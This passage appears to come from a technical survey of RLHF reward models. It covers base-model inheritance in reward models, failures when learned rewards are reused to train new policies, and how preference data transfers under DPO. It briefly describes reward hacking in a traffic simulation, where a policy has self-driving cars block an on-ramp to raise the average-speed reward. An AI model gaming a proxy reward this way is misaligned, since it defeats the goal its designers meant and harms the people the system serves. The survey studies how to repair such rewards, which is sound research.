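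The differences may also have survived partly because the researchers used low-rank adaptation, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones. Training all the weights might remove more of what the base model contributed. The researchers appear to have trained each combination only once, so the figure of 100,000 pairs is rough, and it covers only two small models and one pair of values.

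This persistence is unsurprising because the Bradley-Terry loss depends only on the score gaps between answers in the dataset, and comparisons of answers to ordinary requests rarely involve a choice between love and freedom. Where the data provide little guidance, the reward model's scores depend largely on what its weights already encoded. A more varied dataset might therefore reduce the persistence more than a larger one of the same kind, though the experiments did not test this.

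### Favouring the family's answers

One-word answers are unlike the text that reward models normally score, but Malik and colleagues tested full answers in an appendix to the RewardBench 2 paper. They collected eight language models' answers to 977 prompts and had their reward models, built on Tülu, Llama and Qwen models, rank the eight answers to each prompt. They compared ranks because different reward models score on different scales. The eight answers did not need to be equally good, because every reward model ranked the same answers. If Qwen-based reward models rank Qwen's answers higher than Llama-based ones do, the quality of those answers cannot explain the difference.

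Malik and colleagues found that reward models ranked answers from their own base model, or from its post-training line, slightly higher than other reward models did. The preference data also had an effect, as reward models trained on the Tülu data, which includes answers from Tülu 3 8B SFT, ranked Tülu's answers higher than reward models trained on Skywork data did. But the effect of the base model remained when they looked at each dataset separately.

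Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, looked for a related effect in five public reward models. For each of 4,800 answers, they measured how likely a particular language model was to write it, relative to a panel of other models, and compared that with the reward. The correlations were weak, averaging about 0.1 in size, though each reward model had correlations of 0.2 to 0.4, positive or negative, with some language models. These larger correlations correspond to 4 to 16% of the variation in how a reward model ranks answers. Some of this may reflect quality, since a good language model may also be more likely to write good answers. The result shows that rewards vary with how typical an answer is of particular models, but not that each reward model favours its own base.

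Research on language models that act as judges gives reason for caution about assuming that models generally prefer their own text. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) tested 20 judges on pairs of equally good answers and found that eight favoured their own and nine favoured the other model's. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) did not detect a preference among models for their own text, although it cites a study in which judges from four model families favoured other models in their own family by 3 to 8 points. These judges write out a verdict instead of returning a score from a trained layer, so the results may not apply to reward models.

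### How the base model affects accuracy

The base model also affects how well a reward model does on benchmarks. The table gives the best RewardBench 2 results that Malik and colleagues obtained from each base after training on the combined Skywork and Tülu data:

| Base model | Average | Factuality | Mathematics | Safety | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, pretrained only | 64.9 | 72.0 | 61.2 | 82.7 | 54.1 |
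| Tülu 3 8B SFT | 68.2 | 73.3 | 57.9 | 89.8 | 60.6 |
| Tülu 3 8B DPO | 68.7 | 75.2 | 62.8 | 86.0 | 64.0 |
| Tülu 3 8B, final | 68.7 | 76.4 | 61.7 | 86.4 | 62.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.8 | 74.3 | 61.7 | 89.6 | 76.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, pretrained only | 68.2 | 69.9 | 68.3 | 83.1 | 71.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 73.3 | 74.7 | 71.6 | 79.8 | 87.6 |
| Tülu 3 70B SFT | 72.2 | 80.8 | 67.8 | 86.9 | 83.1 |
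| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 76.1 | 81.3 | 69.9 | 88.4 | 88.3 |

A reward model seems to inherit the strengths and weaknesses of the model it was built on. Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct is good at mathematics, and the reward model built on it outscores both 70-billion-parameter reward models in mathematics but has the lowest safety score in the table. The reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct has a slightly higher average score than the one built on Tülu 3 70B SFT, which is almost nine times as large.

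*A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues, 2025) compares reward models trained from 40 chat models of 0.5 to 10 billion parameters. All were trained on the same small dataset, with a separate search for a good learning rate for each. In December 2024, Llama 3 models were the base for about half of the top 30 entries on the RewardBench leaderboard. In each of the paper's three size groups, however, the best base beat the Llama 3 model by 3 to 14% in relative terms. Models from the Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 families consistently beat Llama 3.

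The best base model in one experiment may not be the best in another. Ahrabian and colleagues got a slightly higher score from Tülu 3 8B SFT (84.2) than from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct (83.2), whereas Malik and colleagues found Llama 4.6 points ahead. Ahrabian and colleagues also found that Tülu's later training stages lowered the score to 80.2, while Malik and colleagues saw no such drop in the average. The two groups used different benchmarks and very different amounts of data. Both comparisons also measured only accuracy, and the most accurate reward models in Malik and colleagues' PPO runs, those built on Llama, gave poor results.

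### Does inheritance explain the failures in policy training?

Inherited preferences seem like a natural explanation for those poor PPO results, but the explanation has several problems. In its favor, Fein and colleagues suggest that sensitivity to particular models' styles might account for part of the advantage of matched reward models.

Christian and colleagues traced differences between model families to pretraining. In Malik and colleagues' PPO runs, however, the matched and mismatched reward models came from the same pretrained model, and the 2026 study did not compare two post-trained versions of one pretrained model.

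A reward model's preference for one family's answers does not by itself affect PPO training, because all the answers come from one policy and lowering every score by the same amount has no effect. The preference could matter if its effect on the score varied from one answer to the next. A Llama-based reward model might then pull the policy towards Llama's style, while one built on the same model as the policy would reward it for staying close to its own style. No one has tested this, and it is not obvious that sounding more like Llama 3.1 8B Instruct would make a policy worse at mathematics or coding.

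It is also unclear whether preferences among single words affect longer answers. In 2025, Christian and colleagues used an optimisation method from jailbreak research to search for high-scoring answers of several tokens, and found similar patterns. But those answers were short, and the method selects strings for their scores rather than producing ordinary replies. A preference for "freedom" over "love" would also barely register in the nine tests that Malik and colleagues used to evaluate their policies.

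A policy also inherits preferences from its starting model. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, trained Qwen and Llama chat models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on two preference datasets, using both DPO and PPO. They then measured how the models balanced honesty against kindness when commenting on, for example, a friend's bad cake. The starting model seemed to have a more lasting effect than the dataset or the training method. But every PPO run used the same reward model, ArmoRM, so the study cannot show how a different base for the reward model would have changed the results.

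Repeating Malik and colleagues' experiment with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct as the policy could show that the match between policy and reward model matters, but not why. To test whether inheritance is the reason, researchers would also have to change one inherited preference on its own. They could do this in a copy of the base model before reward training, much as Christian and colleagues did with words of authority, and then repeat the policy training. If the policy's results changed, the preference would be a cause. If only its choice of words changed, the poor PPO results would need another explanation, such as low reward variance, which researchers should measure in the same runs.

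People, or a judge from an unrelated model family, would have to compare the policies' full-length answers. ArmoRM, the stand-in for human preference in several studies from earlier sections, would be a poor choice. It is built on Llama 3 8B and is one of the ten reward models in which Christian and colleagues found the difference.

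## Do learned components that develop together come to depend on each other?

A reward model might also be hard to reuse because it developed alongside one policy and works properly only with that policy. Researchers have found this in simulated robots, where a reward that had successfully trained one policy often failed to train a new one from scratch. Those experiments used networks far smaller than any language model. The few comparable tests on language models, all with 8 billion parameters or fewer, have not found the same failure.

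### Freezing a reward and starting again

McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, worked with HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged robot whose true reward is its forward speed minus a penalty for effort. They withheld this reward from the learning system and used it only to label pairs of short clips and to grade the final policies.

McKinney and colleagues trained a policy and a reward network together in a loop. The policy acted, the system labelled pairs of clips of its behaviour, the reward network trained on the labels, and the policy trained further on the updated reward. After 50 rounds and 2,000 labels, they froze the reward and ran a relearning test, training new policies on it from random weights. If the reward captures the task, a new policy should learn to run about as well as the original.

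The researchers kept the number of labels the same and varied how long the original policy trained between rounds of labelling, so that its total training ranged from 1 million to 8 million time steps. For each setting, they ran the loop ten times and trained five new policies on each frozen reward. Longer training made the original policies better and the new ones worse. Anyone choosing a reward to reuse by its original policy's performance would therefore have picked one of the worst for training new policies.

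The proposed cause is the data used to train the reward network. The system collected about 40 labels per round, so by the time it had 200, the policy had trained for about 100,000 steps in the shortest setting and 800,000 in the longest. By then, the policy in the longest setting already runs well, and most clips of it show good running. When McKinney and colleagues compared example datasets, the clips from the shortest setting ranged from bad to good, while those from the longest were mostly near the top of that range. A reward network trained mostly on good clips has few examples from which to learn that stumbling is worse than walking. This does little harm to the original policy, which no longer stumbles, but a new policy starts out stumbling and gets poor guidance from the reward network.

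McKinney and colleagues present this as a hypothesis, and their experiment does not isolate it. A direct test would keep the long training but add labelled clips of bad running and check whether the new policies recover. In a grid world of 10 by 10 cells, training the original policy for longer did not harm the new ones. McKinney and colleagues suggest that in such a simple world the original policy usually finds the best behaviour under the current reward in every round, and a new policy then finds the same behaviour.

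### Why a series of rewards can teach more than the last one

In *EvIL*, Sapora, Swamy and colleagues (2024) found similar failures with rewards learned from demonstrations. They used inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for a reward under which an expert's behaviour scores higher than the learner's. When they froze the final reward and trained new policies on it in the same environment, a four-legged robot called Ant ended with a negative return, and three other robots stopped improving well short of the expert's performance.

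One explanation for this dependence is that modern algorithms save computation by alternating between a small update to the reward and a small update to the policy. The reward then only needs to improve the current policy. Older algorithms trained a policy to completion after every change to the reward, so each reward had already gone through something like a relearning test, in which a new policy is trained from scratch on the learned reward.

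Suppose a robot keeps falling over early in training, and the reward learns to penalise falls. Once the robot stops falling, new comparisons between it and the expert contain no falls, and later updates can gradually erase the penalty. The robot still keeps its balance because its weights have retained the skill. The original policy learned from the whole series of rewards, but only the last one is left to reuse, so a new policy has to learn balance from a reward that no longer penalises falling.

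Sapora and colleagues made three main changes. They trained the reward on the behaviour of all past policies, averaged five reward networks, each with its own policy, and occasionally restarted a policy from scratch, more often early in training. New policies then did much better on the frozen reward, although two of the robots learned slowly.

To speed this up, they added a term to the reward that changes how fast a policy learns without changing which policy is best. As in Razin and colleagues' theory, a policy can learn slowly even from a correct reward. Finding the term took 300 rounds of evolutionary search with 64 candidates each, or about 19,000 partial training runs, which is practical only where simulation takes little compute.

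### Arbitrary scores in places the policy never visits

A second experiment by McKinney and colleagues shows a simpler way a learned reward can fail when it is used to train a new policy. A wall with a narrow gap divides a 20-by-20 grid into an inside and an outside half, and the true reward is for staying inside. The original policy soon stays inside, so there are few labels for the outside. The reward network's scores there are largely arbitrary, and some are very high. A new policy that fully optimises the frozen reward may head for one of these high-scoring cells.

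With a single reward network, some new policies did much better than their originals, but almost as many did much worse, with returns near zero. Every new policy did at least as well as its original when the reward was the average of five networks. The original policies performed about the same with one network or five, so the benefit of averaging appeared only in the relearning test.

Averaging helps because the networks' arbitrary scores differ. If the errors on 200 unvisited cells are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of one point, the largest will be about 2.7 points above zero. Averaging five independent networks cuts the standard deviation to 0.45 and the largest error to about 1.2 points, which is less likely to exceed the score for staying inside. Averaging does not reduce errors that all five networks share.

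A learned reward can pass a relearning test and still be wrong. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) trained a reward network in a grid world where an agent earns one point for reaching a goal block. The network learned to output 0 when it could see a goal block and 1 when it could not. This works because the agent covers the block when it reaches it, so the network outputs 1 at that moment.

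New policies trained on this reward did about as well as policies trained on the true one, even in a changed world with two goal blocks. There the network output about 0 for reaching a block and slightly less than 0 otherwise. Both scores were wrong, but reaching a block still scored higher. Michaud and colleagues point out that the reward would fail badly if the agent could make the blocks disappear without reaching them.

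### A reward that mostly survived retraining

Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, report better results with a reward that is only partly learned. A person writes a first version, and the system learns a correction to it from preferences. In a traffic simulation, the written reward is the average speed of the vehicles. A policy can raise that average by having self-driving cars block an on-ramp so that no other vehicles can join the motorway.

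In each round, the system trains a policy on the current reward and collects preferences between that policy's behaviour and the behaviour of a separate reference policy. The training loss encourages the correction to lower the written reward where it is too high and leave it unchanged where it already agrees with the preferences.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues then froze the repaired rewards and trained new policies in simulations of traffic, pandemic restrictions and insulin dosing for a diabetic patient, using three random seeds for each. The new policies were near-optimal in all three simulations. Training for longer than the repair process left the traffic results about the same or better and improved the pandemic results, but performance in the insulin simulation eventually deteriorated. They advise training a new policy for about as many steps as the repair process used.

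Two features of this method might explain why it did better than the HalfCheetah rewards. The written part gives some guidance about behaviour missing from the data, and the reference policy keeps adding examples that differ from what the current policy does. But Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues ran the relearning test only on repaired rewards, so it cannot show which feature mattered or whether these tasks are just more forgiving. The insulin result depended on the amount of training rather than on one particular policy. That also matters to people who reuse a reward, since they may well train for longer than the people who built it.

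### When a better part makes a worse system

*Fixes That Fail* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2021) describes a related problem that can occur in systems made of several learned models. A self-defeating improvement makes one model better on its own test but makes a model that uses its output worse, even after the second model is retrained. The paper contrasts this with ordinary software, where a module has an explicit specification and a better version can safely replace the old one. A learned model has no such specification, and the model that uses its output may have come to rely on any regularity in that output, including mistakes.

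Suppose an upstream model *v* feeds a downstream model *w*, and ℓ is the downstream test loss. Wu and colleagues split the downstream model's avoidable error into three parts:

$$\begin{aligned}
\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(w \circ v) - \ell(w^*)\big] ={}& \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(w^\dagger \circ v) - \ell(w^*)\big] \\
&+ \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(w^\dagger_{\mathcal H} \circ v) - \ell(w^\dagger \circ v)\big] \\
&+ \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(w \circ v) - \ell(w^\dagger_{\mathcal H} \circ v)\big]
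\end{aligned}$$

Here *w\** is the best possible solution to the task, *w*† is the best that any model could do with *v*'s output, and *w*†_H is the best that a model of the chosen type could do with it. The first line on the right is the upstream error, which is large when *v* loses information that the task needs. The second is the approximation error, which occurs when the downstream model is too simple to make full use of *v*'s output. The third is the estimation error, caused by limited data and imperfect training. A change that improves *v* can still increase any of these errors.

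When two upstream models feed the same downstream model, the best version of one depends on the other. Wu and colleagues call the cost of a poor pairing the upstream compatibility error:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(w^\dagger_{u,v} \circ (u,v)) - \ell(w^\dagger_{u,v} \circ (u,v^\dagger_u))\big]$$

where *v*†_u is the ideal partner for *u*, and the downstream model makes the best possible use of each pair.

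A hypothetical system uses two filters to check 100 emails, 50 of them spam. Neither filter ever flags a good email. Filter *v* catches 30 of the spam emails, and filter *u* catches the other 20, so a downstream model that rejects any email flagged by either filter makes no mistakes. If a new version of *u* catches the same 30 emails as *v* instead, its own accuracy rises from 70% to 80%. But the two filters now give identical output, so retraining the downstream model can't help it find the 20 spam emails that both miss. The system's accuracy falls from 100% to 80%, and the compatibility error rises from zero to 20 percentage points.

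### Detecting cars and pedestrians

Wu and colleagues also tested a system of the kind a self-driving car might use. An upstream model estimates disparity, the distance by which a point shifts between the left and right camera images. The system converts this into a three-dimensional map, and separate models detect cars and pedestrians in it. The original upstream model had learned to minimise errors in depth. Training it to minimise errors in disparity instead cut its average disparity error from 1.28 to 1.21. Wu and colleagues retrained the detectors each time, using two detector designs, and measured their average precision in three dimensions, where higher is better:

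| Detection task | Detector | Original upstream model | Improved upstream model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | Point-RCNN | 39.91 | 38.75 |
| Cars | Frustum PointNet | 33.64 | 32.78 |
| Pedestrians | Point-RCNN | 34.42 | 27.64 |
| Pedestrians | Frustum PointNet | 43.02 | 43.10 |
| Pedestrians, trained on nearby ones only | Point-RCNN | 30.53 | 34.20 |
| Pedestrians, trained on nearby ones only | Frustum PointNet | 44.10 | 46.14 |

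For cars, upstream error probably caused the drop. The new model was more accurate within 20 metres but less accurate beyond that, where most of the cars are. The drops are only about one point and were published without error bars, so they could be partly noise.

The test for pedestrians covered only those within 20 metres, so the better upstream model should have helped. Wu and colleagues think that noisier data about distant pedestrians made it harder for the detectors to learn what a pedestrian looks like. When they removed distant pedestrians from the training data, both detectors did better with the improved upstream model than with the original. For Point-RCNN, however, this was partly because its score with the original model fell from 34.42 to 30.53. The best Point-RCNN result in the table still uses the original upstream model.

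Each detector in this system uses only one learned upstream model, so the experiment does not test compatibility error. Wu and colleagues illustrate that error only with constructed examples much like the spam filters. Their real system supports the more modest claim that a model's score on its own test can rise because of the wrong kind of improvement.

### Fixing one part of an image captioner

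Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2017), in *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, studied a system that captions photographs. One component lists the objects and activities it detects, a language model turns the list into 500 possible captions without seeing the image, and a third component picks the caption that fits the image best. To find out which component was most worth improving, they had crowdworkers correct each one's output, then passed the corrected version to the rest of the system. Other workers rated the final captions for 1,000 images.

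Sometimes a correction made the caption worse. In a photograph of a teddy bear wearing glasses, the first component had wrongly detected a computer. After workers removed the computer from the list, the language model produced a caption about a person, because it assigned a low probability to a bear in glasses.

Before any corrections, 57.8% of captions were satisfactory. Correcting only the detected activities lowered the share to 57.1%, a difference of about seven images, while correcting everything the first component detected raised it to 68.0%. Correcting the language model alone gave 59.3%, and correcting the final choice of caption gave 73.6%. All the corrections together raised the share to 86.9%.

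Nushi and colleagues describe the components as entangled, and examples like the teddy bear support this, but the overall effect is small. The gains from improving the three components separately add up to 27.5 percentage points, and improving them together gained 29.1, so the improvements were close to independent on average. Nushi and colleagues also did not retrain the later components, which might have adjusted to better input. Their result is therefore weaker than a self-defeating improvement in Wu and colleagues' sense, which has to persist after retraining.

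### Mutual adaptation and simple mismatch

Malik and colleagues' PPO results fit the definition of a self-defeating improvement, because building the reward model on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct raised its benchmark score but produced a worse policy. The error decomposition classifies possible causes but cannot identify the actual one. For example, if the reward model's scores are too close together for the policy to learn from in the time available, that resembles an estimation error.

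The analogy has limits, because information in the detection and captioning systems flows only one way. A depth model, for example, never changes in response to a pedestrian detector. Preference training always changes the policy in response to the reward model, and if developers also retrain the reward model on the policy's latest answers, the two adapt to each other, as in HalfCheetah. This can produce a reward model that works only with the policy it developed alongside.

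A frozen public reward model has not adapted to the borrower's policy, though it may have developed in a loop with another one. Its problem with the new policy is mismatch. Dependence on mutual adaptation can also make a borrowed reward model fail. A mismatched reward model should work with the policy it was built for and fail with others, while a reward that depends on mutual adaptation should fail even with a fresh copy of its original policy, as the HalfCheetah rewards did.

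The remedies also differ. Sapora and colleagues' changes have to happen while the reward is still developing, so someone who downloads the finished reward cannot make them. That person can still reduce a mismatch by training the reward model further on answers from the new policy.

### What the language model evidence shows

Malik and colleagues' result is evidence of mismatch. They kept all their reward models frozen during PPO, so mutual adaptation during policy training can't explain the advantage of the matched models.

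The closest thing to a relearning test across language models comes from *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models*. Its method updated a public 8-billion-parameter reward model using the changing answers of Llama 3 8B Instruct. The researchers then used the result to train a different policy, Mistral 7B Instruct, with one round of DPO. If the reward model had become specialised to the Llama policy, it should have done worse with Mistral than the original reward model did. Instead, it did better:

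| Reward model used to train Mistral | Win rate on AlpacaEval 2, corrected for length (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 19.4 |
| Original | 42.0 |
| After one update with the Llama policy | 45.5 |
| After two updates | 46.8 |

The updated reward model may have helped its own policy slightly more. After two rounds of training, the Llama policy reached 54.1%, compared with 43.4% for ordinary repeated DPO with a frozen reward model. But it already led 38.4% to 33.6% after the first round, before the reward model had changed, probably because the method also selects the best checkpoint. Subtracting that earlier lead leaves a gain of about six points, close to Mistral's 4.8.

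This test covered only one pair of policies and a short training run. The reward model also only had to rank Mistral's answers to form training pairs for DPO. As with best-of-N sampling, the size of the gaps between scores made no difference, so the test could not reveal the kind of failure that Malik and colleagues saw with PPO.

In Wolf and colleagues' small simulation, some reward models were trained only on the latest policy's answers and then used to train a restarted policy, which is close to a relearning test. Restarting was the safest choice, though it should have been risky if the HalfCheetah result carried over to language models.

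A likely reason is that a restarted language model can already write passable answers, so it does not have to learn the basics from the reward model, as a randomly initialised robot does. The same is true of almost any policy that someone would train with a public reward model, so the HalfCheetah failure is a poor guide to what will happen in that case.

Some newer methods deliberately adapt the policy and its reward model to each other. *Cooper* (2025) updates the reward model while the policy trains, and *EvoLM* (2026) does the same with a model that writes grading criteria. In *EvoLM*, joint training produced a better policy than training the grading model first and then freezing it, but joint training also had an extra source of preference pairs. These results show that adaptation can help the policy being trained, but they provide little evidence about whether the finished reward model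 would work for another policy. The reward model in Huang and colleagues' R2M depends on one policy by design.

Mutual adaptation would be most likely to cause trouble after many rounds of training against fresh human labels, such as the five Meta ran for Llama 2. No one seems to have published a relearning test on a reward model from a pipeline of that size.

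## Does preference data transfer between models better than a trained reward model does?

A preference dataset has no weights, so it cannot inherit anything from a base model or depend on one policy the way a reward model might. Training on a dataset collected for another model usually helps, but models that have already had a lot of post-training often learn more from answers they wrote themselves. Most of the controlled evidence comes from DPO on policies with 1 to 9 billion parameters.

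### What comes with a dataset

Whoever builds a preference dataset chooses its prompts, the models or people who write the answers, and the judge who compares them. The prompts determine which tasks a new policy practises. The answers reflect their writers' habits, such as length and layout, and the labels reflect one judge's taste. UltraFeedback, for instance, has four answers to each prompt, written by various models and rated by GPT-4.

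Someone reusing a preference dataset can change its prompts, answers or labels separately, which is impossible with a reward model's weights. They can keep the prompts and have their own policy answer them, or have another judge compare the same answers if they distrust the labels. Researchers can also keep the prompts and the judge fixed and change only the source of the answers to see how much it matters.

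### What DPO learns from answers the policy would not write

The gradient of the DPO loss suggests why the source might matter. Let *m* measure how far training has separated the chosen answer from the rejected one:

$$m = \log \frac{\pi(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}$$

Each pair then moves the weights in the direction

$$\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi(y_c \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi(y_r \mid x)\big]$$

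At the start of training, the policy is identical to the reference, so *m* is zero and σ(−β*m*) is one half for every pair. DPO therefore initially gives every pair the same weight, whether the policy would generate those answers often or never.

Suppose β is 0.1 and training multiplies the odds of the chosen answer against the rejected one by 10,000. The loss on that pair falls from 0.69 to 0.34, regardless of how likely the policy originally was to write either answer. If it originally gave each answer half the time, it now gives the chosen one 99.99% of the time. But if each answer started with a probability of 10⁻⁶⁰, the chosen one might rise only to 10⁻⁵⁸, and the policy would still almost never write it.

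A policy is very unlikely to generate any particular long answer, even one it has written before, so the value of a preference pair depends on how well the effect of training on it generalizes to other answers the policy writes. A comparison between two of the policy's own answers probably generalizes well, but two answers in another model's style may differ mostly in ways that never arise in the policy's writing.

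Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, derive the policy that minimises the DPO loss when the chosen and rejected answers are drawn independently:

$$\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{p_c(y \mid x)}{p_r(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Here *p_c* and *p_r* are the probabilities of answer *y* among the chosen and rejected answers. The policy learns any difference between the two groups, including differences unrelated to quality. Suppose 30% of chosen answers contain emojis, 10% of rejected ones do, and the answers do not otherwise differ. With β at 0.1, the optimal policy's odds of using emojis are more than 700,000 times what they were before training. Real training raises the odds by much less.

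Preference data collected for another model also has an advantage, because it can contain good answers that the policy almost never writes. PPO learns only from what the policy writes, so it would rarely discover them. DPO can learn from them, but Pan and colleagues prove that it has no direct way of making a good answer more likely if that answer is missing from the data. Their proof treats answers separately, whereas in a real network learning one answer also affects similar ones.

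### Training on a smaller model's answers

In *CROCO*, Zhang, Basirat and Elliott (2026) compared the two sources using EuroLLM-9B, a chat model for European languages. It wrote 64 answers to each of 20,000 prompts, and a public reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, scored them. Each DPO pair consisted of the highest-scoring answer and one that scored about two standard deviations below the average. They trained on seven languages, both separately and together, which gives 14 settings, and tested the results on 32 tasks. They then repeated the experiment with answers from aya-3B, a smaller multilingual model.

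With its own answers, EuroLLM-9B improved in 10 of the 14 settings. Changes across all 14 ranged from −1.3 to +3.6 points and averaged about +0.5. With aya-3B's answers, it improved in eight settings, and changes across all 14 ranged from −0.7 to +1.7 points and averaged about +0.1.

Much of this depends on a few unstable tasks. The best result with borrowed answers, in Danish, comes almost entirely from an 11-point jump on DanWiC, which tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Without DanWiC, the Danish gain is 0.1 points with borrowed answers and about one point with EuroLLM's own. The best result with EuroLLM's own answers, in Italian, also depends heavily on a nine-point rise in one of three tasks.

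These results show weak transfer, meaning the borrowed data helped less than the model's own. They are not good evidence of negative transfer, where borrowed data leaves a model worse off than no further training. The six losses with borrowed answers were all 0.7 points or less, and the two largest losses in the comparison came from EuroLLM's own answers. The same borrowed answers did cause clear negative transfer when Zhang and colleagues used them for supervised fine-tuning instead of DPO. Training EuroLLM-9B to imitate aya-3B's highest-scoring answers lowered its scores in all 14 settings, by 2.5 to 10.3 points. DPO was probably safer because it compares two answers from the same model, so the weaknesses they share largely cancel out.

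Zhang and colleagues conclude that the source of the answers explains the gap, not their quality, but the experiment cannot separate the two because aya-3B is a third of the size of EuroLLM-9B and scores lower on the tests in every language. They also sampled its answers at a temperature of 0.1, compared with 0.7 for EuroLLM. A lower temperature makes sampling less random, so its 64 answers to each prompt were probably very similar and left less to choose between. Training aya-3B on EuroLLM's answers would have helped to separate the two explanations, but they do not report that experiment.

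### Training on a stronger model's answers

Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, avoid part of this problem by borrowing from stronger models. They used the same UltraFeedback prompts throughout and changed only the answers and labels. When a single model wrote the answers, they sampled five and paired the ones that the reward model ArmoRM scored highest and lowest. The figures are win rates on AlpacaEval, corrected for length:

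| Source of the answers | Choice of preferred answer | LLaMA-2-7B-Chat | LLaMA-3.2-1B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | – | 12.6 | 14.2 |
| The policy itself | ArmoRM | 22.4 | 22.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B | ArmoRM | 15.9 | 24.6 |
| Mistral-7B | ArmoRM | 15.5 | 19.4 |
| One from Gemma, one from Mistral | ArmoRM | 14.1 | 20.0 |
| One from Gemma, one from Mistral | Always Gemma's | 13.3 | 10.3 |

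LLaMA-2-7B-Chat learned far more from its own answers than from Gemma-2-9B's, although Gemma is a much stronger model. LLaMA-3.2-1B-Instruct scored slightly higher on AlpacaEval when trained on Gemma's answers than on its own, but lower on Arena-Hard, another chat benchmark (15.9 against 18.9).

The bottom two rows use identical prompts and answers. ArmoRM scored Gemma's answer higher about 70% of the time, so always labeling Gemma's answer as preferred reversed roughly 30% of the labels. Training on the always-Gemma labels lowered LLaMA-3.2-1B-Instruct's win rate below its starting value, which is negative transfer, though its Arena-Hard score still rose. When the preferred answer always comes from the same model, that model's habits become the most reliable difference between chosen and rejected answers. Huang and Goyal found that the trained policies had picked up such stylistic differences,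 including emoji use.

They propose a score for each pair that rewards a clear difference in quality and penalises other differences:

$$\mathrm{DCRM} = \frac{\sigma(r_\Delta) - 0.5}{e_\Delta + p_\Delta + 1}$$

Here *r*_Δ is the reward gap, *e*_Δ is the number of token edits that would turn one answer into the other, and *p*_Δ is the gap between the log-probabilities that the starting policy gives the two answers. The average score of a training set correlated at 0.59 with the improvement on AlpacaEval.

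The log-probability gap may explain why the two policies responded differently to Gemma's answers. For LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, the gap averages 32 on pairs of its own answers and 92 on Gemma's pairs. For LLaMA-3.2-1B-Instruct, it averages 120 on its own pairs and 85 on Gemma's. Borrowed pairs may therefore work well when the policy assigns the two answers similar probabilities, regardless of which model wrote them. Developers who borrow data can select such pairs. When Huang and Goyal chose the highest-scoring pairs from Mistral's existing answers, the win rates of both policies rose by about two points.

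### Policies that learn more from borrowed answers

Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization*, found that some policies do better with borrowed answers. They ran two rounds of DPO on each of three policies, using either UltraFeedback's answers or the policy's own in each round. A small preference model, PairRM, supplied all the labels. These are again length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2:

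| Answers used for training | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Zephyr-7B | Phi-2 (2.7B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.6 | 8.1 | 5.8 |
| UltraFeedback's | 27.7 | 20.8 | 6.0 |
| The policy's own | 34.0 | 13.7 | 4.2 |
| UltraFeedback's, then UltraFeedback's | 27.8 | 23.8 | 6.4 |
| UltraFeedback's, then the policy's own | 40.6 | 33.3 | 4.9 |
| The policy's own, then UltraFeedback's | 36.4 | 22.2 | 5.7 |
| The policy's own, then the policy's own | 44.5 | 19.2 | 5.6 |

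Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already been through Meta's full post-training, always gained more from its own answers than from UltraFeedback. The Zephyr checkpoint, which had only been through supervised fine-tuning, gained more than twice as much from UltraFeedback at first, but after that its own answers worked better. Phi-2 did slightly better with UltraFeedback throughout and got worse when it started with its own answers, though differences of a point or so may be noise.

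Sun and colleagues interpret this as two stages of alignment. In their view, a weak policy first needs varied examples to learn what the judge prefers, because it rarely writes a good answer itself, and once it can write good answers, it gains more from high-quality examples. To test this, they trained Zephyr on answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which were better than UltraFeedback's but less varied. Used in the first round of training, the Llama answers raised Zephyr's win rate to only 13.5, about the same as its own answers did. Used after a round of UltraFeedback, they raised it to 29.3, compared with 23.8 for more UltraFeedback and 33.3 for Zephyr's own answers.

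UltraFeedback's early advantage may come partly from teaching Zephyr to write fuller answers, not only from its variety. Zephyr initially wrote very short answers. One round of training on UltraFeedback more than doubled their average length, while training on Zephyr's own answers increased it by about half. The benchmark corrects for length, but a policy that has learned to answer more fully may also answer better.

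Sun and colleagues choose between the two sources by having the judge compare the policy's own answers with the dataset's for each prompt. The source that wins more comparisons supplies the training data. Before training, the policy's answers won 62% of comparisons for Llama-3, 40% for Zephyr and 23% for Phi-2. Sun and colleagues also ran the experiment on Qwen2.5-1.5B and Pythia-6.9B, which both learned more from UltraFeedback. Across all five models and both rounds, the test picked the better source in 14 of 15 cases.

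### The quality of the preferred answers

Pan and colleagues used only answers from other models in their main experiments and still got large gains. They trained Tülu 3 8B SFT on UltraFeedback prompts, collecting five answers of differing quality to each prompt and ranking them with a public 27-billion-parameter reward model. They then varied either the chosen or the rejected answer while keeping the other fixed.

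The AlpacaEval 2 win rate rose from 25.8 to 36.5 as the chosen answer improved from second-worst to best, with the worst answer always rejected. Changing the rejected answer while always choosing the best one moved the win rate only between 33.6 and 36.5. The starting policy scored 12.7, so training on even fairly poor borrowed answers doubled its win rate.

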